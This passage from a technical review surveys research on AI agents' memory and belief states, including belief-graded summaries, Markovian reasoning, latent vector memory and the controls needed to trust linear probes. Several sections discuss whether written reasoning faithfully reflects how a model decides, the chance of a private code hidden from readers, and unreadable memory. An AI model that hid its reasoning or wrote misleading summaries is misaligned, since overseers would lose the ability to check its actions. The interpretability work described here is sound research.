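| Agent after training | Average wrong guesses | Peak memory, in tokens |
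|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| Summary without belief grading | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Summary with belief grading | 9.0 | 800 |

The graded agent did at least as well as the agent with the full history and used 60% less memory. The agents had trained with digits and were tested with letters, so the graded agent had learned more than a set of familiar codes. But this grader works only in tasks where a program can calculate the correct belief.

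For other tasks, Lidayan and colleagues used a grader that measures how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from its new belief:

$$
\text{grade}(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi(o_t \mid \text{task},\, b_t,\, a_t,\, b_{t+1}).
$$

They tested it in a coding task where the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions before it submits a Python function. Ten hidden tests then check the function.

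| Agent after training | Tests passed | Functions passing all ten tests | Peak memory, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% | 1,408 |
| Summary without belief grading | 45.5% | 31.4% | 420 |
| Summary with belief grading | 47.9% | 35.6% | 601 |

In the paper's detailed results, grading cuts the gap relative to the full-history agent from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for functions that pass every test. Both reductions are smaller than the one in the paper's headline, from 21% to 8%. The benefit is real, but for tests passed it is not much larger than the variation between training runs. Grading also halved the number of training steps needed.

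Like a forward-predictive loss, this grader also rewards details that the task doesn't require. The graded summaries were longer, as the memory figures reflect. To push in the other direction, Lidayan and colleagues tried penalising length in a separate experiment:

$$
\text{penalty} = -k\,\max\!\big(0,\ \max_t |b_t| - T_{\min}\big).
$$

The penalty depends only on the length of the longest belief in an episode, which determines how much memory the agent needs. Beliefs of up to $T_{\min}$ = 400 tokens incur no penalty, which keeps the model from cutting useful facts to save a few words.

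The agents had to answer several questions by searching a database. They trained on two questions at a time and then faced up to 16.

| Agent after training | Correct answers out of 2 | Correct answers out of 16 | Peak memory with 16 questions, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1, rebuilt for this comparison | 0.75 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL without length penalty | 0.73 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
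| ABBEL with length penalty | 0.67 | 3.45 | 729 |

With 16 questions, the penalised ABBEL agent scored 40% higher than MEM1 and used 67% as much memory. ABBEL scored the same without the penalty, so the higher score must have come from something else, possibly from keeping reasoning out of the memory. With only two questions, MEM1 did better. With 16, even the best agent answered fewer than four correctly.

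One of the penalised summaries also contains a readable sentence about the wrong building, an error that a reader could easily miss. The question was whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue, but the model had recorded that a building at 110 West 7th Street was taller.

### Testing whether the text is needed

In ABBEL, only the text reaches the next step. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) applied the same restriction to answering a single question in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. A language model often writes out its reasoning before answering, but the question remains in its input, so the answer may not depend on that reasoning. The researchers removed the question once the model had finished reasoning, so it had to answer from the reasoning alone. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current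 state, which here is the written reasoning.

The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$
R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}').
$$

The trained model $\pi_\theta$ receives a higher reward when its reasoning makes the correct answer more likely than the original model's reasoning did. A penalty also keeps its writing close to the original model's, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The reasoning is capped at 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task.

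| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

Removing the question made little difference except in general knowledge and school maths. The difference in school maths may not come from removing the question, because two simpler ways of training the model reached about 62%. The reasoning also became more useful to a reader. On the addition task, the original model listed the numbers and gave the wrong total, while the trained model added them one at a time and wrote down each running total.

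To test how much the answers depended on the text, Viteri and colleagues deleted or altered parts of it. On average, this reduced accuracy by 8.9 percentage points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 25 points on science questions, but on addition problems the model that could see the question lost slightly more. The design partly explains the larger loss when the question is hidden, since a model that can see the question can still use it when the text is damaged. The test therefore confirms that the model needs the text, but not that it uses the text the way a person would read it.

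A better test for a private code is to give the text to a different model. Reasoning written by the trained Llama model also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2 predict the correct answers, and GPT-2 is unlikely to decode a sophisticated hidden message. This resembles the cart-pole test, in which a new policy could learn from an existing world model. However, the text would also help other models if it simply stated the answer. Viteri and colleagues accept that their model could work out an answer while reading the question and write plausible reasoning afterwards. They claim only that the text is sufficient for predicting the answer, not that it records how the model found it.

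In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) repeatedly delete text from a model's context during one long piece of reasoning. The model reasons in chunks, the first of which is 8,000 tokens long. Before each new chunk, the program erases everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model then continues for another 4,000 tokens. Over five chunks, it can reason for 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens with never much more than 8,000 in context.

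On competition maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one that kept all 24,000 tokens of its reasoning in context. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 points lower, so the extra chunks were useful. They would probably have helped much less if each reset had erased the model's progress. The model trained with resets also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning, while the one with its full reasoning in context stopped improving near its training limit.

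The main purpose of the resets was to save computation. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones in view, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. With regular resets, it grows in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 chip with resets and 27 months without them.

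They also varied how much text the model carried across each reset. Carrying 2,000 tokens worked almost as well as carrying 4,000, but carrying 1,000 reduced accuracy throughout training. This suggests that the model uses the text it carries, although the smaller settings also gave it less room to think within each chunk. Crosswords are harder because the model loses any word it has found unless it writes that word down again. Large models without special training remained competitive on crosswords, but the resets exposed clear limits.

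The carried text is less convenient to read than an ABBEL belief. It is the end of a long train of thought, perhaps the last 3,000 words, and has no separate list of what the model currently takes to be true. The resets only require the text to contain enough for the model to continue, so it can be disorganized.

### Newer models and things that are hard to describe

The summaries in these experiments mostly record facts that began as text. In *MNIST-PRO*, models have to describe fragments of handwritten digits, which are harder to put into words. In the two-digit version, the model moves a small square window around the image to find both digits and read them in order. In two of the setups, it sees only what is currently in the window and has to rely on its earlier written thoughts or on a grid map that it fills in as text. Unlike an ABBEL belief, this text accumulates, so the model can't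 accidentally overwrite an earlier note.

None of the ten models, all available by mid-2026, got more than 28% of the two-digit sequences right with either kind of written memory. Most of them could read at least 80% of the sequences when they saw the whole image. Here are four of them:

| Model | All earlier images kept | Written thoughts only | Thoughts and grid map | Glimpses merged into one image afterwards |
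|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 5% | 20% | 14% | 35% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 18% | 15% | 10% | 49% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 22% | 6% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude-5-Opus | 13% | 13% | 15% | 67% |

Replacing images with text can't fully explain the low scores, because these models also did badly when they kept every image. However, Gemini-3.7-Flash reached 47% in an ordinary conversation, where it kept its images, thoughts and actions together, compared with 28% with a written map.

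For the last column, the researchers took the glimpses each model had collected while relying on written thoughts, placed them correctly in one image and asked the model to read it. Claude-5-Opus improved from 13% to 67%, so it had often seen enough to answer but had not kept the information in a usable form. Some of the improvement, though, comes from the program placing the glimpses, which the model previously had to do itself.

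Mistakes persisted here too, even though the text was never overwritten. The researchers examined 39 failures in which Gemini-3.7-Flash had recorded two digits. In 17 of them it had misidentified a digit at some point, and in 15 of those it kept the wrong digit in its final answer. The grid map helped it search. With the map, 13.6% of its moves returned to places it had already seen, down from 45.1% without it. But the model still missed one of the digits completely in 23 of 100 episodes, compared with 24 without the map.

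### Does the text determine what the agent does?

A correct summary is of limited use to an observer if the agent doesn't act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's beliefs relate to its choices. In the study, the open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent could see the whole grid at every step and carried no summary, so the results apply only indirectly to agents such as ABBEL.

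In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly answered that it was. They chose these cases from known failures, so the results don't indicate how common the problem is. The question might also have led the agent to consider a fact that it had not considered when it chose its move.

The researchers then interrupted the agent at many points in its reasoning, made it choose a move and asked it six questions about the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of its six answers also switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Most of the changes in preferred move therefore had little to do with these basic facts, although the agent could have changed its view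 of something the questions didn't cover.

The belief-action gap itself measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, given what the agent appears to believe:

$$
R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].
$$

Here $q$ is the agent's belief, estimated by probes of its internal activations, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. $g$ is how desirable the agent seems to find each state, judging by its past choices. On average, the gap shrank from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, so reasoning made the agent's actions fit its estimated beliefs better. These figures are rough because, with four moves to choose from, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45% afterwards.

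The written reasoning strongly affected the agent's choices. When Okcu and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from a different situation, the agent gave a 60–67% probability to the move that suited the other situation and only 13–17% to its own original move. Adding one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct usually changed its preferred move. The preferred move changed in every case where the agent gave less than 70% to the move it would eventually have made, and in 62.5% of cases where it gave that move at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move less than 10% of the time.

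So text can control an agent's action without accurately describing the world. A summary might include a recommendation that influences the action more than the facts beside it, which could mislead anyone reading the summary to understand the agent. In Lidayan and colleagues' tests of untrained models, for example, Gemini's summary in the waistcoat game ended with a plan to ask about embroidery. A person could read every fact in that summary correctly and still misjudge why Gemini asked its next question. In their later training experiments, the researchers instructed the model not to mention future actions in its belief, which should reduce this risk.

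### Better memory that people cannot read

Text also takes time to write. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written summary with 12 learned vectors that go directly into the model's input. Four carry evidence that holds regardless of the unseen facts, such as an earlier search result. The other eight represent competing possibilities, each with a weight that the agent updates as it learns more.

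This arrangement is closer to a belief state than most written summaries are. If a mug is equally likely to be in the cabinet or the sink, one vector can represent the mug in the cabinet and another the mug in the sink. A memory that stored only a separate 50% chance for each place would also allow a 25% chance that the mug was in both and a 25% chance that it was in neither.

Ding and colleagues compared their agent with PABU, which carries its memory as text. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in words, both agents used language models trained for the task:

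| Agent | Tasks completed within 30 actions | Tokens written per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABU | 86.5% | 499 | 42.0 seconds |
| LAMB | 92.5% | 211 | 18.5 seconds |

The gap was larger on a set of simulated science experiments, where LAMB succeeded 83.5% of the time and PABU 61.5%. PABU often repeated actions that had already failed (20% of its actions in ALFWorld), while LAMB never did.

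LAMB's training used labels from the simulator's record of the true state, including facts that the agent could not see. Such labels would not be available in every environment. Without them, LAMB completed 86.5% of household tasks within 30 actions, the same as PABU, so its advantage on this measure may come as much from the labels as from storing memory in vectors.

Researchers can recover facts from LAMB's 12 vectors, though nobody can read them directly. A linear probe trained on the four vectors of shared evidence could pick out an earlier observation from four options 98% of the time, even eight steps later. Another language model given PABU's text managed this only 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. PABU's summaries were readable but left out most of these observations. However, the researchers probing LAMB had to know what to look for and supply the four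 options, whereas anyone can read a written summary without deciding on a question in advance.

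## How can one check that a probe has found the state the agent uses?

Researchers can rule out other reasons for a probe's success, then change the state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. A high probe score alone doesn't show that the agent uses the state. For example, a probe recovered earlier observations from LAMB's vectors, but this did not show that the agent acted on those observations.

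To train a linear probe, researchers take the agent's internal numbers $h_i$ and the true value $s_i$ of a fact, such as a pole's angle, at each of $N$ steps. They find the weights $W$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert s_i-(Wh_i+b)\rVert^2 .
$$

The probe should be tested on whole episodes left out of its training data, because neighbouring steps are so alike that it could otherwise score well by memorising near-copies of the test data.

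### What else could explain a high score?

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The fact was already easy to read from the input | Train the same kind of probe on the raw input |
| The probe worked out the fact itself | Train the probe on an untrained network, or on random labels |
| The fact is in the state, but the agent doesn't use it | Change the fact in the state and watch what the agent does |

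*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that had learned to predict orbits. A linear probe on the network's activations estimated the gravitational force on unfamiliar orbits with a correlation of 0.91. The same kind of probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read.

Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this test for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

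Hewitt and Liang found that probes with common default settings were much more powerful than they needed to be. Linear probes were among the most selective, but more flexible probes were better at finding the grammatical links between words.

Swapping labels between whole episodes is a better control for an agent than scrambling them step by step, because it preserves patterns over time. A pole usually hangs down early in an episode and stands upright later, so a probe could predict its angle from the step count. A probe that relies on this pattern will still score well with swapped labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on networks that track a changing state. On a task with two equally likely answers, probes with swapped labels scored about 50%, while those with the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

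An untrained network is a useful control because random weights can pass on readable information about the input, as they may have done in the navigation experiments.

None of these controls shows that the agent uses the fact. Testing that requires an intervention, such as erasing the one direction that the probe found. If the agent then behaves as before, it may still have a second copy of the fact elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that erasing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the erasure would show whether the fact was still there.

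### When does a network have a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these controls into a definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function can read the robot's place on a floor plan from its internal numbers:

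$$
g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).
$$

Here $w$ is the real room, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the network up to the layer being probed and $g$ is the probe. On the right, $\varphi$ is a person's simplified description of the room. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify. The two sides only need to match approximately.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

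- The model is learned if no equally simple function could read the same fact from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read the fact from the output. Otherwise the task itself may have forced the network to represent it.
- It is causal if changing the fact inside the network changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. It is causally complete if the fact determines the whole output.

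A variable can affect a network's output without being everything the network uses to produce it. For example, one network learned to predict the next character in product reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. When researchers fixed that neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, the network wrote positive text. But the network also needed other information, because whether a review is positive doesn't determine its next character.

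Some facts that probes found in earlier experiments fail these conditions. The blind navigators' position was part of their input, so finding it in their memory would not show that they had learned it. The researchers had trained the foragers to report their position, so it was part of their output. Finding floor plans in the navigators' memory is more informative, since neither the current input nor the next action contains one.

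Li and colleagues define a world model by what a network represents internally, whereas the theorems about agents with many goals derive a model from an agent's choices. A program that predicted every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table would not have a world model under Li and colleagues' definition. Their definition is also weak in that it requires a network to represent the current state, but not to predict what an action will do.

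### Measuring deep inside a gap

An agent trained with observational dropout may copy the observation into its state at each peek. If the copy is perfect but the state is useless between peeks, a probe for a yes-or-no fact would score 100% on steps with a peek and 50% on the rest. With a 50% chance of a peek at each step, the probe would average 75%, which hides the failure between peeks. Researchers should therefore report a probe's accuracy separately for each number of steps since the last peek.

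This requires a lot of data because long gaps are rare. At p = 10%, only 1.2% of steps come exactly 20 steps after a peek. Recording 10,000 steps would give about 120 examples.

The raw-input control also has to change, because a probe on a blank frame is too easy to beat. The control should instead use what the agent has already received. If a probe on the state beats a probe on the last real frame, the agent has probably updated its state during the gap. If it also beats a probe that receives the last frame and every action since, the network has done some calculation that a linear probe could not.

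A probe's success is better evidence of a learned model when a pole is swinging, and its motion is far from linear, than when the pole is close to upright. Close to upright, the motion is almost linear, so a linear probe could predict the pole's angle from the last frame the agent saw and the pushes that followed. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a sequence of partial observations often contains enough information to reconstruct the full state. In Pong, for example, the ball's velocity is the difference between its positions on two screens, so finding that velocity in an agent's memory may show only that the agent kept both screens.

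Researchers also need to intervene during a gap between real observations, because a new observation would replace the edited state. If the pole is at 120° and they change the state to represent 100°, the next push should suit a pole at 100°. They should compare this edit with a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance might alter the push.

### Changing the memory of maze agents

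Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened on agents that had to remember a maze. Each maze was a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles on about 30% of its squares, and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 patch around it. Its memory was a recurrent layer of 128 units. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact, so it could take a shorter route next time. The trained agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes.

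The researchers converted each route into a 21 × 21 image and used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of weighted sums, one from the memory and one from the image, that rise and fall together. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8. These are well above chance, but less striking than they seem, because the method searches for the best match among many numbers. With 4,000 samples, 128 random numbers and 441 unrelated random pixels would still give a top correlation of about 0.5.

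To test whether the agent used these directions in its memory, Li and Liu gave it a memory state taken from the best route and scrambled parts of it:

| Memory given to the agent | Typical steps before it settled on a route |
|---|---|
| Its own | 250 |
| State from the best route | 50 |
| The same state, with everything except the key directions scrambled | 50 |
| The same state, with the key directions scrambled | 250 |

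The key directions therefore contained what made the transplanted state useful. In the detailed results, disturbing them removed the benefit of the transplant and returned the agent to its normal speed. The paper's introduction reports that disturbing them doubled path length and halved success, which those results don't show.

The experiment also doesn't show that these directions hold a map. They were found by matching memory to routes, which consist of the agent's own moves. The agent could have stored a series of turns without storing where the walls were. A probe for walls it had passed but could no longer see would be a better test.

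### Directions that move

A recurrent network may keep a fact but store it differently from one step to the next. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied a world model that predicts the motion of two discs bouncing around a square. Its state has 192 numbers. The model received five frames, missed two and received one more, then predicted 12 steps without further observations.

In earlier work, the same researchers had found that they could change a disc's velocity by adjusting the state along just four directions. The model then predicted a future that suited the new velocity. In the new study, they followed this correction through the later steps. They measured how much of its squared length stayed in the original four-dimensional space, and how much lay in a space that they updated at every step:

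| Steps after the change | In the original space | In the moving space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

They calculated the moving space from the network's own update rule. If $\delta_0$ is a small change to the state and the matrix $J_k$ describes how changes at step $k$ affect the next step, then

$$
\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,\delta_0 .
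$$

Suppose a state has two numbers, $(a, b)$, and each step turns them into $(-b, a)$. A correction of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and then $(-1, 0)$. The correction lies along a single direction at each step, but that direction changes between steps, so a probe that reads only the first number will find the correction at the start, miss it one step later and get the wrong sign after two.

The moving correction still affected the model's predictions. When Chen and Liu restarted the model with the correction their formula predicted, most of the original edit's effect remained. The same happened in an LSTM.

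Some movement is inevitable because changing a disc's velocity soon changes its position. But this can't easily explain such a large drop after one step of only a quarter of a time unit. If the model stored position and velocity in fixed directions, each scaled to its normal variation, about 99% of the correction would still have been in the original space.

Chen and Liu tested edits, not probes, so they did not show that a fixed probe would fail. Their model has a fixed decoder, more flexible than a linear probe, that reads the discs' positions and velocities at every step. In the orbit experiment, a single linear probe for all time steps reached a correlation of 0.91, and separate probes for each step reached 0.96. Internò and colleagues prefer the single probe because separate probes can adapt to the planet's changing position and so do part of the calculation themselves.

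When an agent has gaps between observations, a sensible test is to train one probe just after a peek and another later in the gap, then compare how well both work at the later point. If only the later probe works, the agent has probably changed where it stores the fact. If neither works, the agent may have lost the fact or stored it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

### Training a model can change what it contains

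Researchers sometimes test a model by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on the fact they want to read. Internò and colleagues compare this to the observer effect in physics, where measuring something disturbs it. Fine-tuning the whole orbit network on a small set of examples reduced the correlation with the true force from 0.91 to 0.05, though results varied widely between tests. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65.

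Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. After fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the network's internal numbers, while mass remained easy to read. Internò and colleagues argue that the narrow data led the network to discard information about speed and distance. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned network might conclude that the original had never represented the force.

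The opposite error occurred with simulated supernovae. The original networks predicted the explosions poorly, and linear probes for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the extra training had added information that the networks previously lacked.

Fine-tuning can still show how readily a network applies its knowledge to a new task. The network may have scored low on orbits partly because it didn't draw on what it knew about force. But to find out what information an agent carried through a gap in observations, researchers need to keep its weights fixed.

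### A fact can be available but absent from the state

Vakalis separates three questions about what a world model represents. Could the model have learned the fact from its training signals? Can a probe recover it from the finished state? If several sources could have supplied the fact, which one does the state depend on?

In one of her artificial environments, a hidden setting controlled how strongly each frame depended on the last. A simple calculation on pairs of frames recovered 81% of the variation in this setting, but probes recovered essentially none from the model's state. Tracking the setting would have reduced the model's prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When she also trained the model to report the setting, a probe recovered 78% in one run, while a second run needed a stronger training signal. Hiding observations may therefore not make an agent store a fact if remembering it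 barely improves the reward.

Another experiment comes close to testing the main idea behind hiding observations. The model could get a fact directly from individual frames or infer it from changes over time. To find out which source it used, Vakalis replaced the information from one source with that from another episode and checked whether the probe's reading changed.

The model relied on individual frames in every run, even in a setting where removing the information from changes over time would have increased its loss more. When the model was trained without the direct cue in the frames, a probe recovered 90% of the variation from changes over time. The model could infer the fact over time, but did so clearly only when it could no longer read it from a frame. This supports hiding observations, although the model predicted rather than acted, and the experiment removed one cue rather than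 whole frames.

Chance also affected the results. In a borderline setting, Vakalis trained 20 models with the same design and data, and only nine stored the fact clearly enough to pass her threshold. Probing a single trained agent could therefore give the wrong impression of what a training method usually produces.

### Why the most compact state can be hard to read

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that no single world model is best for every purpose. Many different models can give an AI agent exactly the same experience, so a designer who wants to test the agent in a simulation can choose the smallest model, the one that best shows what the agent could learn, or one that can run backwards to trace the causes of a bad outcome.

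A smaller model is sometimes easier to read. In one example, a robot goes through a shuffled deck of cards but sees only their colours. The deck has about $8\times10^{67}$ possible orders, but until the robot has been through all of it, it needs only the number of red and black cards it has seen, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. These two counts are also easy to understand.

This kind of simplification merges states that lead to the same future. It doesn't always produce the smallest possible model, because states that all behave differently can still be redundant as a group. Rosas and colleagues remove this redundancy by allowing negative "probabilities", which makes the model smaller but hard to interpret.

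For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which may be live or dead. A screen shows which buttons are live and then goes blank. The agent presses one button, a lamp lights if that button is live, and the machine picks a new setting at random. There are four settings and no two behave alike, so an ordinary model needs four states to carry the setting through the blank. With negative numbers, three are enough:

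| Live buttons | Weight on "both" | Weight on "left only" | Weight on "right only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance that the left button works is the weight on "both" plus the weight on "left only". In the last row this is −1 + 1 = 0, which is correct, and the same calculation works for the right button. The model makes perfect predictions, but a −100% chance that both buttons work has no sensible interpretation.

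The smaller state is also harder to probe. With a separate number for each of the four settings, a linear probe could detect whether exactly one button is live by adding two of those numbers. With the three numbers in the table, a linear probe can get this right for at most three of the four settings, even though the three numbers contain all the information needed.

A person would probably write down two yes-or-no facts, one for each button, which is short and readable. But Rosas and his co-authors measure size by the number of states, and two yes-or-no facts make four states. Their result therefore doesn't mean that every compact description is hard to read. It also concerns exact models that a designer chooses, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks end up with such opaque states.

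To judge what an agent could know, Rosas and colleagues recommend a model that groups histories into one state when they lead to the same predictions. They prove that this is the smallest model an agent could keep up to date from its own actions and observations. In the button example, the model has a separate state for each of the four settings. This is one state more than the minimum, but each state has a clear meaning that a researcher can test with a probe.
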